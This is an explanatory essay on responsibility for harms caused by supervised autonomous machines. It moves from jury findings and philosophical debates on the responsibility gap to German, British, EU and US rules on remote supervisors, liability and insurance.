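The Miami jury put more fault on George McGee than on Tesla, as the questionnaires had suggested. It split the fault 67% to 33%, while the ratings for a machine driver with a human on standby convert to 56% and 44%. But contrary to the prediction that juries would absolve the manufacturer, this jury found Tesla partly at fault. One verdict cannot confirm or refute a general tendency, especially since most claims settle and the cases that reach a jury are unusual.

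Jurors are likely to differ from people answering online. Participants in these experiments read short descriptions and answered alone. The Miami jurors heard an expert explain complacency, learned what Tesla's own data showed about McGee's earlier warnings, and then discussed the evidence with each other. If Avery's explanation worked because it informed people, expert testimony might have a similar effect.

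Blaming someone also differs from deciding who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. They also cite evidence that real juries may respond to the financial effect of their findings. In states where victims who are mostly at fault get nothing, juries were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the fault. The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' own study rarely changed their answers enough to cross such a threshold, even when a calculator showed them the consequences.

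For criminal cases, potential jurors may be the wrong people to survey. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how much blame she deserved. If people tend to blame the operator, that tendency could matter most when police decide whom to investigate and prosecutors decide whom to charge.

### The responsibility gap

None of this establishes whom people should blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines the answer may be nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

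1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns acts partly on what it has picked up from experience, not only on rules that somebody wrote.
3. Its designers therefore can't predict everything it will do, and its operators can't predict it or always intervene in time.
4. So a learning machine can cause harm that no designer or operator sufficiently controlled or foresaw.
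5. The machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
6. For some harms, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible when such a weapon killed the wrong people. Blaming the officer, for example, would sometimes mean blaming someone for actions they could not control. Sparrow also held that it is wrong to kill in war in ways for which nobody can be held responsible, and so concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

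The gap can lead to the crumple zone, although the two sound like opposites. Elish describes operators as filling gaps in accountability. If nobody clearly deserves the blame for a death but people still want someone to answer for it, the operator is the easiest person to find.

The weak point in the argument is the move from the third premise to the fourth. A person can be blameworthy without foreseeing the exact event. The owner of an aggressive dog can be to blame for a bite without knowing in advance whom the dog would bite, or when. Uber could not have predicted how its software would classify Elaine Herzberg from one moment to the next, but it knew that the software might miss something, which is why it put a person in the car. A company that puts an unpredictable machine on the street can be to blame for taking that risk. The Patriot software did not learn, and testing had shown that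 it misclassified targets, so the lack of penalties in that case was not the kind of gap Matthias described.

Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to carry boxes, limits its force and tests it for a year in realistic conditions. The robot then combines two movements in a way no test had revealed and breaks a worker's foot before the supervisor can react. If the testing was as careful as anyone could reasonably ask, it is hard to say who deserves blame. But the same is true when a part snaps after passing every proper inspection, so learning machines may only make a familiar situation more common.

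### Supervisors, and doubts about the gap

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that automated cars and military robots act as subordinates in a collaboration with people, rather than independently. He holds responsible the people who set the machines' goals, supervise them and can stop or modify them, somewhat as a manager is responsible when staff carry out a plan.

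Nyholm's account works well for companies such as Waymo, which monitors its cars and updated thousands of them at once after the school-bus violations. It works less well if "supervisor" means anyone with that job title. The Patriot crews supervised a system whose classifications they could not check, and calling them its managers would not have given them better information. To avoid creating a moral crumple zone, anyone applying the account needs to ask what each supervisor could do, and then look further up the organisation.

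In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that responsibility takes several forms, including having to explain oneself or face sanctions, and that our practices are flexible enough to deal with machines. On his view, we might even respond to the machine itself, for example by correcting it. He is right that a company can owe an explanation for something that was not its fault. But retraining a robot would probably not satisfy a bereaved family who wanted someone to admit to doing wrong. A third of the participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues assigned fault to an AI, but this does not show that blaming a machine makes sense.

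Peter Königs is more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he asks those who believe in the gap to specify when it occurs and why it would be bad. The second question seems more useful. A gap could leave the worker with the broken foot without compensation, or it could make companies careless. A law requiring the company to pay without proof of fault would compensate the worker and give companies a reason to be careful. People may still wish to blame someone, and that wish may have to go unsatisfied when nobody could reasonably have prevented the accident.

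### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached the problem as one of design in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted such control but did not agree on what it was. The paper sets two conditions for it, drawing on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

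One condition, called tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The other, called tracing, is that the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who designed or operates it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

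Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. A robot arm that reliably stops when someone approaches can track the reason for having it stop, even if nobody is watching. People who can veto a machine's actions can still lack meaningful control, as the Patriot crews did.

In Tempe, the car failed to track the most important reason, which was everyone's wish that it avoid pedestrians, because its software did not respond to the fact that one was crossing. Vasquez was there to make up for such failures, but she was looking down, so the car and driver together also failed. The one-second delay before emergency braking is less straightforward, because it did respond to one of Uber's reasons, avoiding dangerous false alarms. The tracking condition relies on someone to judge that a pedestrian's life mattered more in that second, although that judgement is easy.

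Tracing gives an even less definite answer. Vasquez knew that others would hold her responsible for watching the road, but she may not have understood how the software could fail. Uber's engineers were better placed to know that, while its managers knew how loosely the company supervised its operators. If no one person understood both problems, the test drive may not have met the tracing condition. That would count against Uber, which arranged the drive. It would not clear Vasquez, because the conditions are used to assess whether an arrangement keeps people in control, and someone can still behave badly within an arrangement that does not.

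The Austin car correctly stopped for the bus, but then moved after the assistant gave a wrong answer. The car passed the tracking test if tracking means responding to what the assistant said, but not if it means responding to the reason for the law, which is to protect children crossing the road. The second reading is closer to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended. Under that reading, a person's answer does not by itself put a machine under meaningful human control.

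The assistant is a weak candidate for tracing because the prompt may not have made clear what the car would do with the reply. Whoever at Waymo designed the process is a better candidate, provided that person knew how often assistants make mistakes and what the car does when they make one. Neither condition can settle how much blame, if any, the assistant deserves until Waymo publishes its assistants' error rates and investigators establish what this assistant could see.

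## Laws that say who answers for a supervised machine

Lawmakers have to decide who answers for what a robot did, even if philosophers leave open whether anyone deserves blame, because injured people need to know whom to claim from and supervisors need to know what they could be taken to court for. Traffic and aviation law used to place most duties on the person at the controls. Newer laws place many of them on a company, but they differ in whom they name, what that person must be able to do, who pays for an accident and whom the authorities can punish.

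### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in areas the authorities have approved. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, who must be a human being, not a company. The supervisor can work in a control room and doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must be able to switch off its autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

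Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the vehicle can get past only by crossing a solid line. German law requires the vehicle to stop safely, propose a way round and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger anyone. The law also requires the vehicle to refuse an instruction that would put people in danger. Waymo made a similar promise about its own cars.

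The supervisor's main duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal. This is fairer than expecting them to notice every problem, and it avoids the long hours of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. But if the vehicle misreads the road and sends no signal, the supervisor has probably not breached any duty.

A 2022 ordinance required technical supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. The degree may help a supervisor diagnose a faulty sensor, but it would not help much with deciding in a few seconds whether a school bus has its signals on.

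The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. In Germany, car keepers are liable for injuries without proof of fault. For autonomous driving, the limit on this liability is €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, twice the ordinary limit. The keeper must also buy liability insurance that covers the technical supervisor. If a supervisor is liable for carelessly approving a manoeuvre, the insurance can pay the damages, but it does not protect the supervisor from prosecution.

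### Britain's three roles

Britain gives most of the responsibility to companies. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed three new legal roles, which Parliament adopted in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. An authorised self-driving entity is the company that answers for whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A user-in-charge is a person inside the vehicle who could take control but is not driving. If a vehicle can travel without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

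These roles apply only to vehicles that pass a self-driving test. The government must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it and nobody monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". According to the official explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), legal responsibility for a vehicle's behaviour changes only if the vehicle meets this test and the other requirements. A Tesla owner using Autopilot has to watch the road and so would remain the driver.

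The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a request for evidence from December 2025, describes a user-in-charge as someone who is awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. This person doesn't have to watch the road and may look at the car's built-in screen, but not at a phone. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives, so they can't be convicted if the car speeds.

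The protection can continue after the car hands back control. If a car steers towards a cyclist and returns control one second before hitting her, the user-in-charge is not guilty of a driving offence for what the car did unless they then drive worse than a careful and competent driver would. Elish's moral crumple zone depends partly on people treating a late handover as the human's failure, and this rule prevents courts from doing so automatically.

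A car that needs help can issue a transition demand, a warning that the user-in-charge must take over within a set time. That period must be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely until the period ends. After that, the user-in-charge is responsible for the driving, even if they have not touched the wheel. The car must still deal safely with someone who fails to respond. If it fails to do so and runs a red light, the person who missed the warning keeps their protection for that offence.

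The Act sets no length for the transition period. The Department for Transport notes that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, which has become an informal benchmark. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in the studies Zhang and colleagues combined, but some drivers take longer. No fixed period will suit everyone, so the requirement to deal with a driver who does not respond matters more than the exact number.

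The protection has limits. Someone who deliberately interferes with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised area can lose it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes it an offence to use a self-driving car that is obviously in a dangerous state. To rely on the protection, the accused has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. This can be difficult, because the best evidence will usually be the car's own records, which the manufacturer may hold.

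### What the companies must do

The authorised company has general responsibility for making sure its vehicles continue to pass the self-driving test. If a vehicle commits a traffic offence, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The operator has general responsibility for detecting problems during journeys and responding to them. Both must have a good reputation and sound finances.

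It isn't always obvious which company should have prevented an accident. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of an automated lorry that returns to its depot with mud over a forward-facing sensor. Nobody checks the lorry, which leaves again at 5 a.m. and fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would want to know why the operator sent it out. They should also ask the authorised company why the lorry was able to drive itself with an obscured sensor.

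Licensed companies face the heaviest penalties for giving the government false or misleading safety information, or for failing to provide safety information when required. Either offence carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone. A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

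Since a company can't go to prison, the Act also makes individuals criminally liable. The government can require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an offence involving that information, the nominated person is also guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence is guilty too.

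This could avoid one of the problems in the Tempe case, where Uber's managers knew more about weak supervision than Vasquez did but only Vasquez faced charges. But a careless manager who truthfully told the government that the company rarely checked its drivers would commit no information offence, and the government would then have to decide whether to let the company continue.

Companies that avoid the system altogether face ordinary criminal penalties. Running a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, outside an authorised self-driving mode or without a licensed operator's oversight, carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

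### How much of the British law is in force?

Most of this scheme is not in force. According to *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the government's guidance for companies, the remaining provisions are due in late 2027, including the user-in-charge's protection and the duties on authorised companies and operators. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported in late September that the industry was still waiting for the next consultation.

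A few parts of the Automated Vehicles Act are now in force. In January 2026, the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and supplying unsuitable parts expanded to cover software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Permits for automated passenger services became available in May. From 7 January 2027, new regulations will restrict the terms companies can use to market vehicles that are not authorised as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. A name like "Full Self-Driving" could then be a legal problem in Britain even before anyone decides whether it misled a particular driver.

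Until the full Act applies, companies can run pilot programs without a safety driver. The guidance limits remote assistance in these programs to advice, and companies must show how they handle delays and lost connections. They must also report safety-relevant incidents to the government within 24 hours of learning about them.

The Department for Transport had not decided how many vehicles one assistant may support, or what training and working hours assistants should have. But it said their tasks "should not be safety critical". That will be hard to apply to a question like the one in Austin, where a factual answer determined whether the car moved.

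### London's robotaxis and the insurer

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in self-driving cars with a safety driver at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category for minicabs. A licensed driver must therefore be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the car throughout the journey.

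No operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process by then. A driverless service would need a permit from the government and the consent of Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends giving Transport for London the permit power as well. In November the cars still had safety drivers, and Waymo planned to open its own London service to the public in 2027, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*.

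The driver is there to make the service safer, but having one may make it harder for an injured pedestrian to get compensation. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the people it injures. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. This strict liability rule has been in force since 2021. However, a vehicle is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored" by one.

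London's safety drivers have to monitor their cars. The law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that their presence and role appear to exclude strict liability, though this depends on the driver's duties and the car's operating mode rather than on whether someone is in the seat.

An injured pedestrian could argue that "need" refers to the technology, so if Wayve's software can drive safely on its own, the car doesn't need monitoring and the driver is an extra precaution. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the licence requires the driver to be ready to intervene and the authorities have not yet accepted that the software is safe without a driver.

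In any case, the 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on an official list. The government publishes the list in *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), and it was still empty in May 2026. The pilot guidance requires driverless vehicles to be on the list but does not cover services that need a safety driver. Unless the government has listed Wayve's cars since May, strict liability would not apply to them, however a court interpreted "need".

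Now take a pedestrian whom one of these cars hits after braking too late:

| | The car needs a safety driver | The car is listed and nobody needs to monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| **First claim** | Against the driver, for negligence | Against the car's insurer |
| **What the pedestrian must prove** | That the driver was careless and this caused the injury | That the car caused the injury while driving itself |
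| **If the driver had only half a second to react** | The claim probably fails, and the pedestrian must look to the makers of the car or software | This makes no difference |
| **Who pursues the software company** | The pedestrian | The insurer, after paying |

If the safety driver was looking at a phone, the pedestrian has a strong negligence claim and the ordinary motor insurance should pay. The case is harder if the driver was careful but had no time to react. The pedestrian would then have to show that something was wrong with the car, which would require records of what it detected and when. Under strict liability, the insurer pays first and can then claim from anyone else who is liable, so disputes over shares of the blame, like the one between McGee and Tesla in Miami, need not delay the victim's compensation.

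This looks like an accident of drafting. Parliament wrote the 2018 Act for cars that nobody has to watch, and assumed that in any other car the driver would be an adequate person to sue. Evidence about takeover times suggests that this will not always be true. Extending the insurer's liability to any car whose software was steering would fix the problem for pedestrians, and need not change the safety driver's duty to watch.

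### European rules for machines off the road

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as warehouse robots and driverless tractors. It defines the supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery as remote surveillance that need not be continuous, through a device that supplies information and accepts limited orders.

The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and surroundings, and warn of dangers that require intervention. It must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active. The regulation sets these and other requirements that manufacturers must meet to sell the machine. For detailed methods of making robots safe, manufacturers can use a standard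 such as ISO 10218.

These duties fall on the manufacturer and address the right problem. The Patriot crews had a veto but no separate information, while this regulation at least entitles a supervisor to a proper view. But "complete and accurate" is a high standard because, as with Waymo's 3D picture, a machine can't show the supervisor a person it has failed to detect. An ordinary camera would help, as would a stopping system that does not rely on the supervisor.

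The EU's AI Act gives both the manufacturer and the user a role in oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The article also refers to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a worker who can technically stop a production line but expects a reprimand for doing so has little control. Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. Neither article makes the individual overseer liable.

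A 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

The compromise behind the Omnibus also appears to stop the AI Act from applying directly to machinery and let the European Commission add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. A robot maker would then have one set of rules, but the strength of human oversight in factories would depend on the requirements the Commission writes. Road vehicles are already largely outside Articles 14 and 26 because they have separate approval laws.

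The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers who compensates an injured person, which none of these rules determines. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if it was not careless. Software now counts as a product, and a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces.

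The directive's new rules on evidence may be its most useful change for someone injured by a robot. If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant records, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that one is likely. Two identical robots could fall under different laws if the manufacturer put one on the market before the new rules applied and the other after. The directive doesn't apply to London's robotaxis, because Britain has left the EU.

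### American roads and drones

The United States has no federal rule on who may work as a remote assistant for driverless cars, what training they need or how many vehicles each may help. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate the assistants' work. State law largely determines who counts as the driver and who pays after a crash.

NHTSA has focused on the vehicles. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, announced plans for standards based on "behavioral competencies", with tests of how driverless cars perform on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the agency would first ask for public comments and hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Manufacturers do not have to meet the standards yet.

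A test could establish whether a car stops for a school bus. But if NHTSA tested cars with remote assistance switched off, the test would miss a failure like the one in Austin. A better test would include some false answers from remote assistance and check whether the car rejected them.

NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. That would make responsibility clearer in one respect, since nobody could reasonably blame a passenger for not braking in a car without a pedal. But passengers would also have one fewer way to stop the car if the software failed.

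The move from individual to company duties is clearest in the rules for drones. Under Part 107 of the current federal aviation rules, a certified remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight and normally has to keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to fly beyond the pilot's view generally needs a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a Part 108 to cover such flights when they are routine. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says Part 108 would replace the case-by-case approach for qualified operators.

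The FAA's proposal puts the main duties on the operating company. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the company would have to develop training, keep detailed records, and make sure its staff were qualified and fit for duty. It would also be responsible for physical security and cybersecurity, and some staff would need government security checks.

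According to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*, a guide from a training company, people would still serve as operations supervisors, who have final authority over the fleet, and flight coordinators, who oversee flights. Supervisors would qualify through training or experience and would not need an FAA certificate.

This suits highly automated drones better than giving each one a traditional pilot, because the important decisions concern maintenance, software and how many drones one person oversees. It also changes how the FAA can respond to a mistake. The agency can suspend a pilot's certificate after a careless flight, but it can't do that to a supervisor who doesn't have one. It would have to act against the company, which might assign the supervisor to other work.

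Part 108 was not final as of 3 December 2026, although an executive order had set a deadline that DLA Piper calculated as 2 April. The FAA sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July without publishing the text (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review four days before a statutory deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final duties could therefore differ from those in the proposal.

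### One accident in Germany and Britain

Suppose a driverless shuttle stops behind a lorry unloading in its lane. The shuttle could pass by crossing the centre line, so it sends video to a remote worker, who looks briefly and confirms that the way is clear. The lorry partly hides an approaching cyclist. The shuttle pulls out, its own sensors detect her too late, and the collision seriously injures her. The company's tests had found that its workers missed a cyclist in such videos one time in 50, but it had told the government the rate was one in 500.

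The table compares German law with the British law planned for 2027:

| | Germany | Britain, with the 2024 Act fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is named** | The remote worker, as technical supervisor, with separate duties for the keeper and manufacturer | The authorised company and the licensed operator |
| **What the worker must be able to do** | Judge the manoeuvre from the data, refuse it and switch off autonomous driving | Give advice, under rules the government has yet to write |
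| **Who pays the cyclist** | The keeper's insurer, up to the legal limit | The shuttle's insurer |
| **Who can be punished** | The worker, if negligent, while the authorities can also act against the company and its permit | The company and responsible individuals, for the false figure |

The cyclist could claim from an insurer in either country without proving that anyone was careless, but the remote worker's position would differ between the two. In Germany, investigators would start with her, a named person who had a legal duty not to approve a dangerous manoeuvre. Whether she was negligent would depend on how much the video showed and how long she had to study it. She could also point out that the shuttle should have rejected the manoeuvre.

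In Britain, the worker has no special legal role. Prosecutors would have a much clearer case against the company, because an honest figure would have shown a greater risk of this kind of accident. The person the company nominated to answer for its information could be guilty of giving the false figure, as could a senior manager who had agreed to it. If the company had reported its tests accurately, prosecutors would not have that case, and the main consequence might be that the company's authorisation is suspended or withdrawn.

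But the British remote worker is not completely protected, because the immunity for a user-in-charge covers only someone inside the vehicle. Most driving offences would be a poor fit, since the worker was not driving, but the general criminal law would still apply to extreme carelessness. Parliament has protected the remote worker less explicitly than the person in the driving seat, even though the remote worker may know less about what is happening on the road.

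Each law has something the other could use. German law makes the supervisor's powers and duties clear in advance, which helps both the supervisor and investigators. Britain's penalties for misleading safety information target people who could have fixed the problem long before the shuttle and the lorry collided.

### Would supervisors become careless?

Making companies liable could make supervisors less careful. A remote assistant who knows that an insurer will pay and a regulator will pursue the employer has less reason to rewatch the video. Managers can't see whether someone is paying attention, and Uber's safety drivers used their phones despite a ban. Personal liability gives people a reason to be careful even when no manager is watching.

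This argument has some merit, but the threat of personal punishment did not keep Vasquez's eyes on the road. Her case doesn't show how many other drivers the threat deterred, only that a company would be unwise to depend on it. Even when the company is liable, supervisors have other reasons to be careful, including their jobs and the wish not to hurt anyone, and prosecutors can still charge someone who behaves recklessly.

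The stronger reply is that companies control more of what makes supervision work than supervisors do. Suppose a second supervisor would cost £60,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a £5 million accident from 3% to 1%. That would save an expected £100,000 a year, so a company that has to pay for accidents should hire the second supervisor. If the first supervisor had to pay instead, the company would save nothing by hiring a second. A supervisor with £20,000 in savings also could not pay the victim.

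But insurance can make companies careless too. If the premium stays the same whatever the company does, the second supervisor again costs the company money without saving it any. Insurers need to charge more for poorly supervised fleets, and regulators need to be willing to suspend those fleets. British insurers' right to recover what they pay out from others who are liable also helps, if they can get the records to prove their case.

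Personal duties make most sense where the supervisor can carry them out. British law requires a user-in-charge to be awake and sober. Under the 2018 Act, someone who negligently lets a car drive itself when it is not appropriate can't claim from the insurer for their own injuries if that negligence was the sole cause of the accident. A remote assistant could have similar duties, such as not answering when the video is unclear. That would be fair only if the company accepted "I can't tell" as an answer and designed the vehicle to wait safely when it gets that answer.
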